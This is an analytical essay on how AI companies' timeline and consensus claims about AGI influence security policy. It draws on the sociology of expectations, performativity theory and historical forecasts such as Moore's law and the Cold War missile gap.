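# How industry claims of consensus on AI timelines shape security policy

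## What AI companies tell governments about timelines

A timeline claim is a statement about when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a named capability or cause a named danger. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made such claims to legislators, ministries and the UN Security Council. Officials have had to decide what the claims mean for security policy, which covers defence spending, export controls (limits on selling advanced chips abroad), intelligence work and testing AI models for national security risks. Speakers often add a consensus claim, which is a statement that the people who know, or the people building the systems, agree on the date. Because a consensus claim is about what people believe, it can be true even if the timeline claim is false, and vice versa.

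### Speakers and channels

Company heads are the most visible speakers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. Both addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Former executives reach governments in other ways. Eric Schmidt, once chief executive of Google, for example, chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

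Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. Bloomberg's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described it as part of a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026) reported Coxon's statement that the people building AI "earnestly believe" the technology may wipe out humanity before 2030. His statement claims both a timeline and a consensus among AI developers.

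The companies also run policy institutes. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened one in September 2026 on the premise that human-level AI is close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The Anthropic Institute publishes Anthropic's internal data on how much AI now helps to build AI.

How carefully a company words a date depends partly on where the statement appears. Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the White House went out in two versions. On its website, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The formal submission, Anthropic (2025), has the softer wording that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". That wording gives the early end of a range, so an official who read only the web page would have come away with a firmer prediction than the one Anthropic filed.

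An essay can include both the conditions on a forecast and requests for policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". (Scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computing power.) He also asked for mandatory outside testing of the largest models, a government power to block dangerous ones, and tighter export controls on chips to China. Testimony is on the public record, so a later committee can compare it with what happened. Closed briefings to ministries and intelligence agencies usually leave no public record, so outsiders can't compare the date a company gave there with the date it gave elsewhere.

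### The capabilities in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but speakers use the term for quite different things. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An older definition, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces to 1997, came out of a discussion of international security. It covered systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. A defence ministry might care a good deal which definition a witness is using, because a system could do most office work and still be useless aboard a submarine.

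Amodei avoids the term "AGI" and writes of "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields and can use every tool available to a person working remotely, from email to video. It carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The definition is stricter than OpenAI's in some respects, and more of it concerns scale than intelligence.

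Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Politicians have used the word more loosely. Borenstein and Peltz reported that, in the week of the Security Council meeting, President Trump applied it to existing AI while rejecting international controls on the technology.

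Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces the next, more capable AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can involve a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, not just a program rewriting its own code. It is recursive because each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. A rising share of AI-written code at a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of recursive self-improvement on its own, since the extra code may not speed up the following round.

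Much of the uncertainty about dates comes from this loop. If capability *x* grows at a rate proportional to itself, *dx/dt = kx*, the growth is exponential, meaning it increases by a fixed percentage each year. If better AI also raises that percentage, as in *dx/dt = kx²*, then *x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)*, which becomes infinite at the finite time *t = 1/(kx₀)*. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the origin of the word "singularity". Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow any real growth into an S-shaped curve well before that point, but they do not know where the friction will start. Small differences in assumptions about *k* move the date by years.

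### Different dates without disagreement

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" could also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years, and full AGI three to six years after that.

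Suppose two witnesses accept the same forecast of AI progress. One uses "AGI" to mean minimal AGI and tells a committee it will arrive around 2028. The other uses it to mean full AGI and says 2031 to 2034. The committee would think the witnesses disagree about the timeline, although they differ only in what they mean by AGI.

It can go wrong the other way too. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave AGI two to three years, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, worked out as 2028 or 2029. That sounds like Legg's date. But Hassabis means the full range of human cognition, and proposes a stiff test: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. His AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, so the matching dates may hide a gap of several years between two colleagues. (Legg spoke first, and may have shortened his estimate since.)

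In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. OpenAI has had a written definition since 2018, and Brockman could have measured the new model against it.

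### Forecasts, calibration and consensus

A forecast that is useful to an official names an event, a date and a probability. Few timeline claims have all three. "Could emerge as soon as 2027" has an event and a date, but it could mean a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. Amodei's conditional version leaves out how likely the scaling laws are to hold, so it gives no probability for powerful AI. The omission is not always evasion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but might be considerably further out, and he disclaimed "certainty or even likelihood". People tend to drop such caveats when they condense an essay into a briefing note. Company heads are not the only ones who are vague. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the same Security Council meeting that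 the dangers are "real and imminent", a phrase that gives no date, as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Forecasters are calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If someone gives each of fifty separate events a 70 percent chance, about thirty-five should occur. A single hit or miss is little evidence of calibration, and AGI, on any one definition, arrives only once. Nobody can be calibrated about that event alone, so the best available substitute is the speaker's record on smaller predictions whose outcomes are already known.

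A claim of consensus should include which people were asked, what the question was, and how many said yes. Coxon named a group, the people building AI, but gave no count. Even a well-documented consensus would not settle the date. Kanchwala compared Hassabis's window with an earlier, similar one from Amodei and remarked that agreement on a number does not make it right. Forecasters may agree because they rely on the same trend lines or the same colleagues, in which case ten matching forecasts carry little more information than one.

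### Two meanings of "performative"

Critics of the industry often call its timelines performative. The word has two meanings, and people arguing about AI regularly switch between them.

The older meaning of "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A chair who says "the meeting is adjourned" adjourns the meeting by saying so. Sociologists extended the term to statements that help bring something about because people act on them. In everyday speech, "performative" now means done for show, as in a performative apology. The older meaning concerns a statement's effects, and the everyday one concerns the speaker's sincerity. A forecast's sincerity doesn't determine whether people act on it, and a wholly sincere forecast can move billions of dollars.

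In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that talk of AGI steers investment, regulation and research, and so helps bring about a technology that does not yet exist. He calls this pattern "deep hype", in which grand promises are set so far in the future that nobody can verify them now. His account of these effects is plausible, but it does not show that the promises are false, and his premise that AGI is not technically feasible needs separate evidence. The idea of an unverifiable promise fits talk of humanity's long-term destiny well, but it fits Anthropic's 2025 submission badly, because the company named a period less than two years ahead, and that period has now begun.

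People may or may not act on a forecast, whether or not it is accurate. The table shows the four possible combinations for the forecast that AI models will find serious software flaws on their own within two years.

| | The forecast proves accurate | The forecast proves inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **People act on it (performative)** | Investors pay for larger models and ministries for cyber-defence. The models arrive on time. | Investors and ministries spend the same money. The models arrive ten years late. |
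| **Nobody acts on it (not performative)** | An engineer writes it in a private notebook. The models arrive on time. | The engineer writes it in the notebook. The models arrive ten years late. |

A forecaster can be calibrated in either row. Calibration is harder when a forecast is performative, meaning that announcing it changes the odds of the event, but it is still possible. Suppose a new capability has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody predicts it, and that a public forecast of probability *p* attracts enough money to raise the chance to 0.40 + 0.30*p*. An honest forecaster looks for the probability that stays correct after the announcement. Solving *p* = 0.40 + 0.30*p* gives about 57 percent.

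A warning can make the disaster it predicts less likely. If a disaster has a 30 percent chance when nobody speaks, and a warning of probability *p* prompts safeguards that lower the chance to 0.30 − 0.50*p*, then 20 percent is the only forecast that stays correct once it is published. If the disaster then doesn't happen, that is weak evidence that the forecaster exaggerated the risk and equally weak evidence that the warning worked. A company that issued the warning has good reason to prefer the second explanation.

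A chief executive's date can therefore be both a real forecast and performative, so asking which it is presents a false choice. The question also usually implies that the executive is insincere, and neither answer would settle that.

### AI capability in December 2026

Recent results lend support to short timelines. In November 2026 AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list other results that were speculative until recently: an AI-driven translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and AI systems that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.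 Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies. The length of task that models can finish, as measured by METR, has been doubling every few months. Progress is uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating an ordinary computer, according to figures that the AGI Society collected. Human researchers still choose the problems and supply the opening strategies, in VentureBeat's account. AI can now prove unsolved theorems, one of the abilities in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Whether it has the others depends on which ones are tested, and how.

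### Five questions for an official

An official who hears that a dangerous or decisive kind of AI will arrive by a certain year, and that everyone close to the work agrees, has five questions to answer before acting on it:

1. What event does the speaker predict, by what date, and with what probability?
2. Who exactly agrees, how many of them are there, and who is missing from the count?
3. How have earlier forecasts by this speaker and others like them turned out, and what do current measurements of AI show?
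4. What does the speaker gain if the government believes the claim, and what has the speaker given up that someone who did not believe it would have kept?
5. Which measures would still be worth taking if the event came several years earlier than the speaker predicts, or several years later?

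## How a shared promise steers money and rules

Officials have to act on forecasts long before anyone knows whether the forecasts are right. A defence budget takes a year or more to pass and a chip factory takes longer to build, so a ministry that waited for proof would always be late. Scholars in the sociology of expectations study how statements about a technology's future shape what people fund, build and regulate now, and they mostly set aside whether the statements will come true.

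Research on technological expectations owes much to *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), a Dutch doctoral thesis that followed promises at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology (thin filters that separate liquids or gases), and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. At AKZO, what people expected of the project shaped its research agenda and protected it. Scholars from sociology, economics and innovation studies set up the Expectations Network in 2002 to pursue the subject. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) described the change in approach as one "from looking into the future to looking at the future", treating a forecast as a present event that somebody brings about and others respond to. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defined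 expectations as representations, made now, of a technology's future situation and capabilities, which includes claims about AI timelines.

### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's central claim is that people turn promises into requirements. In rough outline, the promise-requirement cycle starts when an engineer or a company promises that a technology will do something useful. Others find the promise credible enough to plan around. Researchers and funders then turn it into an agenda by working out which parts must perform, how well and by when. Managers or ministers set money aside for the agenda and shield it from the usual demand for early results. Rivals feel obliged to follow because they could lose a great deal if the promise is fulfilled and they have done nothing. Their arrival makes the promise look more credible, and a new round starts with more exact targets.

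Governments felt obliged to join their rivals in developing high-definition television before anyone knew which technology would win. Japan's public broadcaster had worked on it since the 1960s, and in 1986 European governments and manufacturers started their own programme to avoid depending on a Japanese standard. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency offered money for high-definition displays. The Europeans gave up their analogue standard in 1993, after American engineers had shown that an all-digital system would work.

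In 1998 van Lente and Arie Rip published two papers that developed the idea. One traced how "membrane technology" went from a piece of rhetoric to a field with its own specialists. The other used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Moore's law has since become the standard example, although it fits the idea well but not perfectly.

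The promise dates from 1965, when Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in a trade magazine that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. At that rate, a chip with about 64 components in 1965 would have about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

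Firms came to accept Moore's rate largely through planning. A firm designing a processor had to guess how many transistors a chip would hold when the product went on sale three or four years later, and its suppliers and customers were already using Moore's rate as their guess. A firm that planned for less risked selling an obsolete product. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) describes this as one of the main functions of a promise early in a technology's life. The promise coordinates many people's expectations and makes the technology seem necessary to them.

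The agenda came in 1992, when the American chip industry's trade association brought engineers together to write a national technology roadmap, which an international version replaced at the end of the decade. The engineers broke the doubling down into tables of requirements for each coming generation of chips, such as the width of the finest lines and the tolerable number of defects. They coloured a cell red where nobody knew how to meet the requirement. A red cell showed equipment makers and university laboratories where to work and gave them a reason to ask for money.

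Much of the protected funding came earlier, so the steps did not happen in a neat order. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers formed a research consortium called Sematech. Congress gave it about $100 million a year through the Pentagon, on the argument that American weapons should not depend on Japanese chips. This promise was therefore already steering security policy five years before the first roadmap.

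Chipmakers felt obliged to keep up with their rivals, and this brought the roadmap's dates forward. In the 1994 edition, engineers expected chips with 180-nanometre features in 2001. In the 1997 edition, they moved that date to 1999 because companies had been racing to get ahead of the published schedule. Moore said in the 1990s that every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the pace his law predicted, and that the law had become almost a self-fulfilling prophecy.

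The promise clearly caused some of the doubling, since companies spent money to meet the roadmap's dates. But Moore drew his line through data that began in 1959, before anyone had promised anything. The roadmap also set targets for both transistor density and clock speed, and in 2001 it projected speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010. Processors on sale in 2010 ran at around 3 or 4 gigahertz. The same companies had accepted both targets and faced the same rivals, yet they kept shrinking transistors and missed the speed target because faster chips got too hot. A shared promise can make an industry try harder, but physical limits still determine which targets it can meet. The scaling laws that Amodei relies on play a similar role in AI, since researchers measured the regularity before investors paid to extend it.

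### Prophecies that change their own odds

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay. In his example, depositors hear that a solvent bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank does fail because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, so his term is a poor fit for many timeline claims. A forecast of AGI by 2030 might have come true even if no one had acted on it.

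Merton had described the opposite case, the self-defeating prophecy, in 1936. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, and their unions then held back the trend he had predicted. An observer who looks only at the outcome will think the prediction was a mistake.

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, later sorted these effects by degree in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a book on financial markets. His categories concern economic models, but they also apply to forecasts. The table applies them to a forecast that some AI capability will arrive in 2028, when without the forecast it would have arrived in 2030.

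| MacKenzie's term | What it means | The 2028 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People use the model | An analyst copies the date into a briefing |
| Effective performativity | Using it makes a difference | A ministry moves money because of the briefing |
| Barnesian performativity | Using it makes the world more like the model | The money brings the capability forward to 2029 |
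| Counterperformativity | Using it makes the world less like the model | New rules put the capability back to 2031 |

MacKenzie's main case was a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published it in 1973, and Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, extended it. Market prices did not match the formula well at first. Traders then bought printed sheets of the formula's prices and used them to find options that looked overpriced or underpriced. Their trading moved market prices toward the formula's, and by the early 1980s the formula described the market closely.

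The reversal came in October 1987. Fund managers had used the same theory to design "portfolio insurance", a strategy that required them to sell as prices fell. On 19 October American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, and the managers' selling added to the fall. The formula assumes that prices move in small, continuous steps, so people using the theory had helped cause the kind of jump it left out. MacKenzie called this only a probable case of counterperformativity, since economists still dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

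Like the traders' price sheets, an AI timeline can change what it predicts, in this case by attracting capital that speeds up development. If a capability needs 100 times the computing power of today's largest training runs, developers who triple their computing power every year will get there in about 4.2 years (the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of 3). If investors believe a short timeline and put in enough money for developers to quadruple their computing power every year instead, the wait falls to about 3.3 years, roughly ten months less. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In January 2025 Altman asserted that the company knew how to build AGI. In April investors led by SoftBank agreed to put in up to $40 billion to pay for AGI research, the largest single funding round for a private technology start-up at the time, according to Belsunces Gonçalves.

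A warning about AI timelines can lead to rules that lengthen them. Suppose a laboratory expects to reach a dangerous capability after four more generations of models, at six months each, and tells legislators to expect it in 24 months. In response, they mandate the kind of outside testing that Amodei has asked for. Testing adds two months to each generation before the laboratory may use the model to help build the next one, so the capability now arrives after 32 months. The forecast was right when the laboratory made it, but anyone who checks the date without considering the law will think it was eight months too early.

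Warnings about AI do not reliably slow its development. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asked why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media, and part of the answer is surely that a frightening technology is also an impressive one. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models. No leading laboratory paused, and investment kept growing. Officials therefore can't assume that a warning will delay the technology it describes. Legislators, investors or both may act on it, and the technology could arrive sooner or later as a result.

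### The certainty trough

MacKenzie had found a different pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), an earlier study of how engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The standard measure of a missile's accuracy is the radius of the circle in which half its warheads would land. The engineers who produced these figures knew, for example, that American crews fired their test missiles from California to the Marshall Islands, and that nobody had ever fired one over the North Pole at a Soviet silo, a route on which gravity would pull on it a little differently. The officers and planners who used the figures had less reason to think about this, and many took them as plain facts about the missile. Doubt rose again among people who opposed the missile programme or preferred bombers.

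MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the people who produce the knowledge. Uncertainty is high among the producers, dips among users and rises again among outsiders and opponents. He called the dip the certainty trough.

Brown and Michael tested the idea on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. In the early 1990s a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. After those hopes had faded, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, and found that people close to the laboratory were more cautious about the next promising field, stem cells. A researcher with a lead role at the Roslin Institute, where scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cells to run into the same problems. A kidney surgeon thought the earlier disappointments would not apply, because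 putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and stem cells were not. Memories of the failures had left fewer people in the certainty trough for animal organs, but a new trough had opened for stem cells.

A British regulator said that officials set up the committee regulating animal-to-human transplants when everyone expected whole organs to be used, so they gave it a transplant surgeon and no neurologists. When researchers later saw possible uses for animal cells in the brain too, the committee lacked specialists in that area. A government that builds an AI safety body around one predicted danger could make the same mistake, even if the prediction about timing is right.

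The trough implies that officials who rely on company briefings will tend to be more certain than the researchers who ran the tests, because the officials only use the companies' knowledge. They also won't feel that anything is missing. A second briefing from the same company won't help much, and a forecast from the ministry's own staff may not either. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, a review of forecasting practice, treats formal foresight as one activity among many informal expectations that already surround a technology. Staff who consult the usual experts will pick up those expectations.

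Hearing from a scientist instead of a lobbyist may not solve the problem. Brown and Michael found that the scientists in their study expressed doubts as researchers but made strong claims when they were raising money. They explained this by treating each scientist as both a researcher who produces knowledge and an entrepreneur who uses it to attract investment. The entrepreneur is in the certainty trough even when the researcher is not. Amodei and Hassabis both trained as scientists and now run companies, so a minister who meets either of them should ask whether he is answering as a researcher or an entrepreneur.

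The pattern fits AI imperfectly. If producers of knowledge are the least certain, the people who build AI should be less certain about dates than the officials they brief. But Coxon said that the builders "earnestly believe" in a catastrophe before 2030. Perhaps laboratory staff, who hold share options, have become as certain as entrepreneurs, or perhaps they have seen results that justify their certainty. MacKenzie measured confidence, not accuracy, so the trough cannot show which explanation is right. The planners who trusted the missile figures too readily may still have had roughly correct figures.

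### Studies of talk about AGI

A few researchers have now applied these ideas directly to AI. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely read two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000), and found four rhetorical techniques in both.

In the first move, the writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that AI could defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan. The second move is to present AI as the natural outcome of history. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of contested research as "deep learning worked". Both writers also admit risks without changing their conclusions.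 And both make their companies seem indispensable without advertising them. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice, and neither essay mentions competitors or revenue. Barkett concludes that two rivals with such different public images would not have converged like this by choice alone, and that something about a leading AI company's position pushes its head to write this kind of essay.

Barkett's reading of the essays is persuasive, but the explanation has much less evidence behind it. Two texts can't show that the position of an AI company is what matters, because the heads of fusion or biotechnology companies might make the same four moves in their essays. Barkett concedes that the study has no comparable negative case and no evidence of how readers responded. The method also risks counting everything as confirmation, since it can treat a writer who hedges as exempting himself and one who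 doesn't as prophesying. Barkett answers that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it. By that standard Amodei deserves more credit than he gets, because he names five limits on even a very intelligent machine, including the speed of physical experiments and the constraints that people impose, and uses them to argue about how fast biology could advance.

Belsunces Gonçalves, whose concept of "deep hype" covers promises too distant for anyone to verify, sorted a set of statements by AI leaders into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what it would do, when it would come and what it would be worth. The other five concern its consequences, from geopolitics to human survival. He argues that vagueness on these points helps companies, because they can keep making a promise with no fixed meaning after any disappointment. This is a useful observation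 about definitions, but he gives no rule for choosing the statements, so readers can't tell how many AI leaders don't fit the pattern. He also dates the pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, when it came out eight weeks before. The error matters because his argument is about which statements set off which reactions.

In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied a larger sample of 31 English-language texts, most from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI and 10 as catastrophist; 5 came from critics of both camps and 3 gave several views. Enthusiasts and catastrophists differed most clearly over economics, including how far governments should regulate AI, but they shared several assumptions. Both treated AI as affecting humanity as a whole and said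 little about which groups would gain or lose. Both also described a single future approaching fast and demanded immediate action. The critics wanted urgent action too, but against present-day exploitation by AI companies. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that this talk of emergency leaves too little time for democratic choice and presents AI companies as the people who understand the problem and should solve it.

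The paper's point about emergencies is its most directly useful finding for a legislator. It follows from how committees work as much as from the 31 texts, which the researchers picked by hand as influential. The paper's second argument, that the companies' short timelines lack a technical basis, has held up poorly. It relied on tests from the era of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, including its failures at arithmetic and its weaker scores on programming problems that appeared after its training. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for generations. The paper also criticised believers in short timelines for relying on anecdotes, but supported the criticism with an anecdote about one disputed product demonstration.

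Galanos's Edinburgh study, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), combined a history of the field since 1955 with interviews of 25 specialists in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019. The specialists complained that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating slightly when they needed to convince a funder. This is the best evidence in the group that promises and funding are connected, because it comes from the people making the promises. But the sample is small and from one country, and it consists mostly of researchers who were seeking grants several years before AI companies were raising tens of billions. Galanos also found that few specialists took part in the public debates that shaped policy, which famous non-specialists dominated. By 2026, the heads of the AI companies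 were addressing the Security Council.

This evidence consists of two essays, 31 hand-picked texts, an unsystematic collection of statements and 25 interviews, all about the people who make promises. None of these researchers checked whether a promise led a ministry official to change a budget.

### Testing the theory

A sociologist can describe how a forecast affects budgets and laws without learning whether it is true. Critics of the AI industry often infer from these effects that a forecast is false, but that conclusion needs its own evidence. If a company would predict AGI by 2030 whether or not it was coming, its prediction gives an official no reason to believe or doubt that AGI will arrive by then.

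The founders of the field never offered the theory as a test of truth, and Brown and Michael deliberately turned away from prediction. Their work helps officials notice commitments that people are making under cover of a forecast, and it remains useful even if the forecast turns out to be correct. It also applies to sceptics. Brown and Michael point out that the Roslin researcher's doubts about stem cells were an intervention, since each expression of doubt made it harder for the field to win support. A professor who tells a parliamentary committee that AGI is a marketing term is also trying to shape the future. If the committee then cancels a programme for testing AI models, the professor's statement has affected policy as much as any chief executive's.

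Hindsight is a more serious problem, because scholars tend to study promises after they have failed, when they are easier to recognise as promises. Sceptics about AI like to cite the "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead that American politicians feared around 1960, but historians write less about the warnings that proved right. The Expectations Network holds that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". That may be true, but nobody can measure how often without a list of all the promises, including those that people kept.

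When Brown and Michael published their study of xenotransplantation in 2003, the technology looked like a failed promise, although the Roslin researcher wondered whether there would be a second phase. In January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore transplanted a gene-edited pig's heart into a patient, who lived for two months, and American regulators have since allowed trials of pig kidneys. The date in the original promise was wrong by a quarter of a century, but the technology was possible all along. An official who had taken the missed date as proof that animal organs would never work would also have been wrong. Galanos makes a related point about AI. Investors lost faith in it during the "AI winters" of the mid-1970s and early 1990s, but researchers kept improving the underlying techniques.

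The best way to guard against hindsight bias is to record expectations before the outcome is known. Galanos did this by interviewing specialists from 2017 to 2019, and Brown and Michael did it in part by asking about stem cells while the field was young. Anyone could do the same with the AI timelines of 2026 if they recorded all of them, not just the boldest.

It is hard to tell whether industry claims about AGI influence investment or merely coincide with it. Altman's claim in January 2025 came three months before investors put money into OpenAI, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users by then, and investors might have put money in for that reason alone. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifts in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles, but does not compare the two. Legg's estimate, one of his own examples, did not change with funding. In 2011 Legg estimated a 50 percent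 chance of AGI by 2028, and he gave the same odds for the same year well over a decade later, after investors had gone from ignoring the field to investing heavily in it.

To find out whether a forecast influenced policy, a researcher can look for a budget request or meeting minutes in which an official cites it as a reason. A draft written before the official heard the forecast is even more helpful. Researchers can also compare two promises that the same people accepted, such as those about chip density and clock speed. A theory of promises should also specify when they fail to influence anyone. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of two areas of nanotechnology, found that broad, open-ended promises were very influential in policy discussions but made companies reluctant to invest. Nobody had worked out who would buy the result, so everyone waited for someone else to go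 first.

Investors put $40 billion into OpenAI in a single round, although on that reasoning they should have waited, since AGI is about as open-ended as a promise can get. A defender of the theory can reasonably answer that OpenAI was by then selling chatbots and programming tools, so investors could see who the buyers were. But if they invested because of products that already sold, the promise of AGI influenced them less than the critics of AGI talk suppose.

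## Earlier forecasts that moved defence policy

Governments have declassified many of the papers behind older defence decisions, so historians can trace a forecast from the people who made it to the spending it led to, and compare it with what happened. Three such forecasts concerned a Soviet missile lead, an atomic bomb and intelligent machines. The missile lead did not exist. The bomb worked, but arrived a year and a half later than its backers had estimated. The programme to build intelligent machines produced useful computing technology, but not the machines themselves.

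### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A month later a panel of outside advisers gave President Eisenhower a secret report on how the United States could survive a nuclear attack. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) became known as the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. It warned that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959, and that American bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable" to them. The panel proposed spending about $44 billion more over five years, including $25 billion on civil defence, when the Pentagon's annual budget was about $40 billion.

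Several people and groups stood to gain if the government believed the warning. Robert Sprague, who led the panel after Gaither fell ill, ran an electronics company with military customers. The Air Force would operate any extra bombers and ICBMs, and the Democrats had an issue for the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained, since he wanted Americans to believe his boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

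American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The figures for 1960 in the table come from the May 1961 memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, and the later figures come from the revised estimate of September 1961.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
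| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The 1960 figures matched the services' budget interests, with the highest from the Air Force and the lowest from the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. But interest can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA operated no missiles and still forecast 150. Analysts had found hardly any launch sites, so they relied on their beliefs about the pace of the Soviet programme, as shown in a memorandum of early September 1961 that the State Department later published.

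In April 1960 a small group of American military and civilian intelligence officers was already doubting forecasts of Soviet missile strength, having concluded that the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, was the only working Soviet ICBM site. Few people could be sure, since American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after Soviet forces shot one down that May. In August the United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The early satellites were unreliable and could not see through cloud, as the writer John D. Gresham points out, but they covered far more ground than the planes. Analysts learned from photographs of the Soviet test ranges what a launch site looked like from above, and they searched the rest of the country for the same layout.

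In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their joint estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to 10 to 25, from 50 to 100 in June. The new estimate appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). For the low figure, the agencies assumed that the Soviet Union had only a few launchers, at Tyuratam and one other complex. For the high figure, they allowed for sites that the cameras had missed, because they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the likely areas. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places that nobody had suspected, and had found nothing at many of the places they had suspected.

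The real number was lower still, with four launchers at Plesetsk in northern Russia and two at the test range. According to the agencies, Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The Soviet threat to Europe was real, however. The same estimate counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries.

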